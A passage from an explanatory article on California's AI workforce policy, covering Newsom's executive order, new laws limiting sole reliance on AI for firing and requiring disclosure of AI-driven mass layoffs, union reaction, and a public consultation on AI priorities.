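The order is more concrete than the 2024 promise because it names documents the public can later ask to see. The 180 days ended on 17 November 2026. The order also calls for agencies to identify ways that collective bargaining has helped workers, which gives unions a stronger position than an invitation to a discussion would.

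Newsom told the state to explore severance standards and "universal basic capital", the idea of giving everyone a stake in income-producing assets. He did not decide who would qualify, how much they would receive, or whether employers or taxpayers would pay. Labor and industry are most likely to disagree on these questions, which better data on layoffs won't answer.

Four months later, he signed several laws that immediately affected employers. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says employers may no longer rely only on AI to discipline or fire someone, and must disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. Employers could still evade both rules. A manager might approve an AI system's recommendation after a glance, and a company might attribute layoffs to a reorganization that AI made possible.

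Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, praised the signing but called for further regulation. She said workers had demanded that the state lead in regulating AI in their workplaces, and "today, we see that begin to happen". She said the new laws had begun "to ensure human oversight over this technology, limit surveillance, and put workers first".

Newsom also invited every Californian to join an online consultation, which his office had announced as a guide to AI's effects on the workforce. The three themes with the strongest support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). Jobs were not among them. Since participants chose to join, the result doesn't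 show that Californians in general worry less about losing work.
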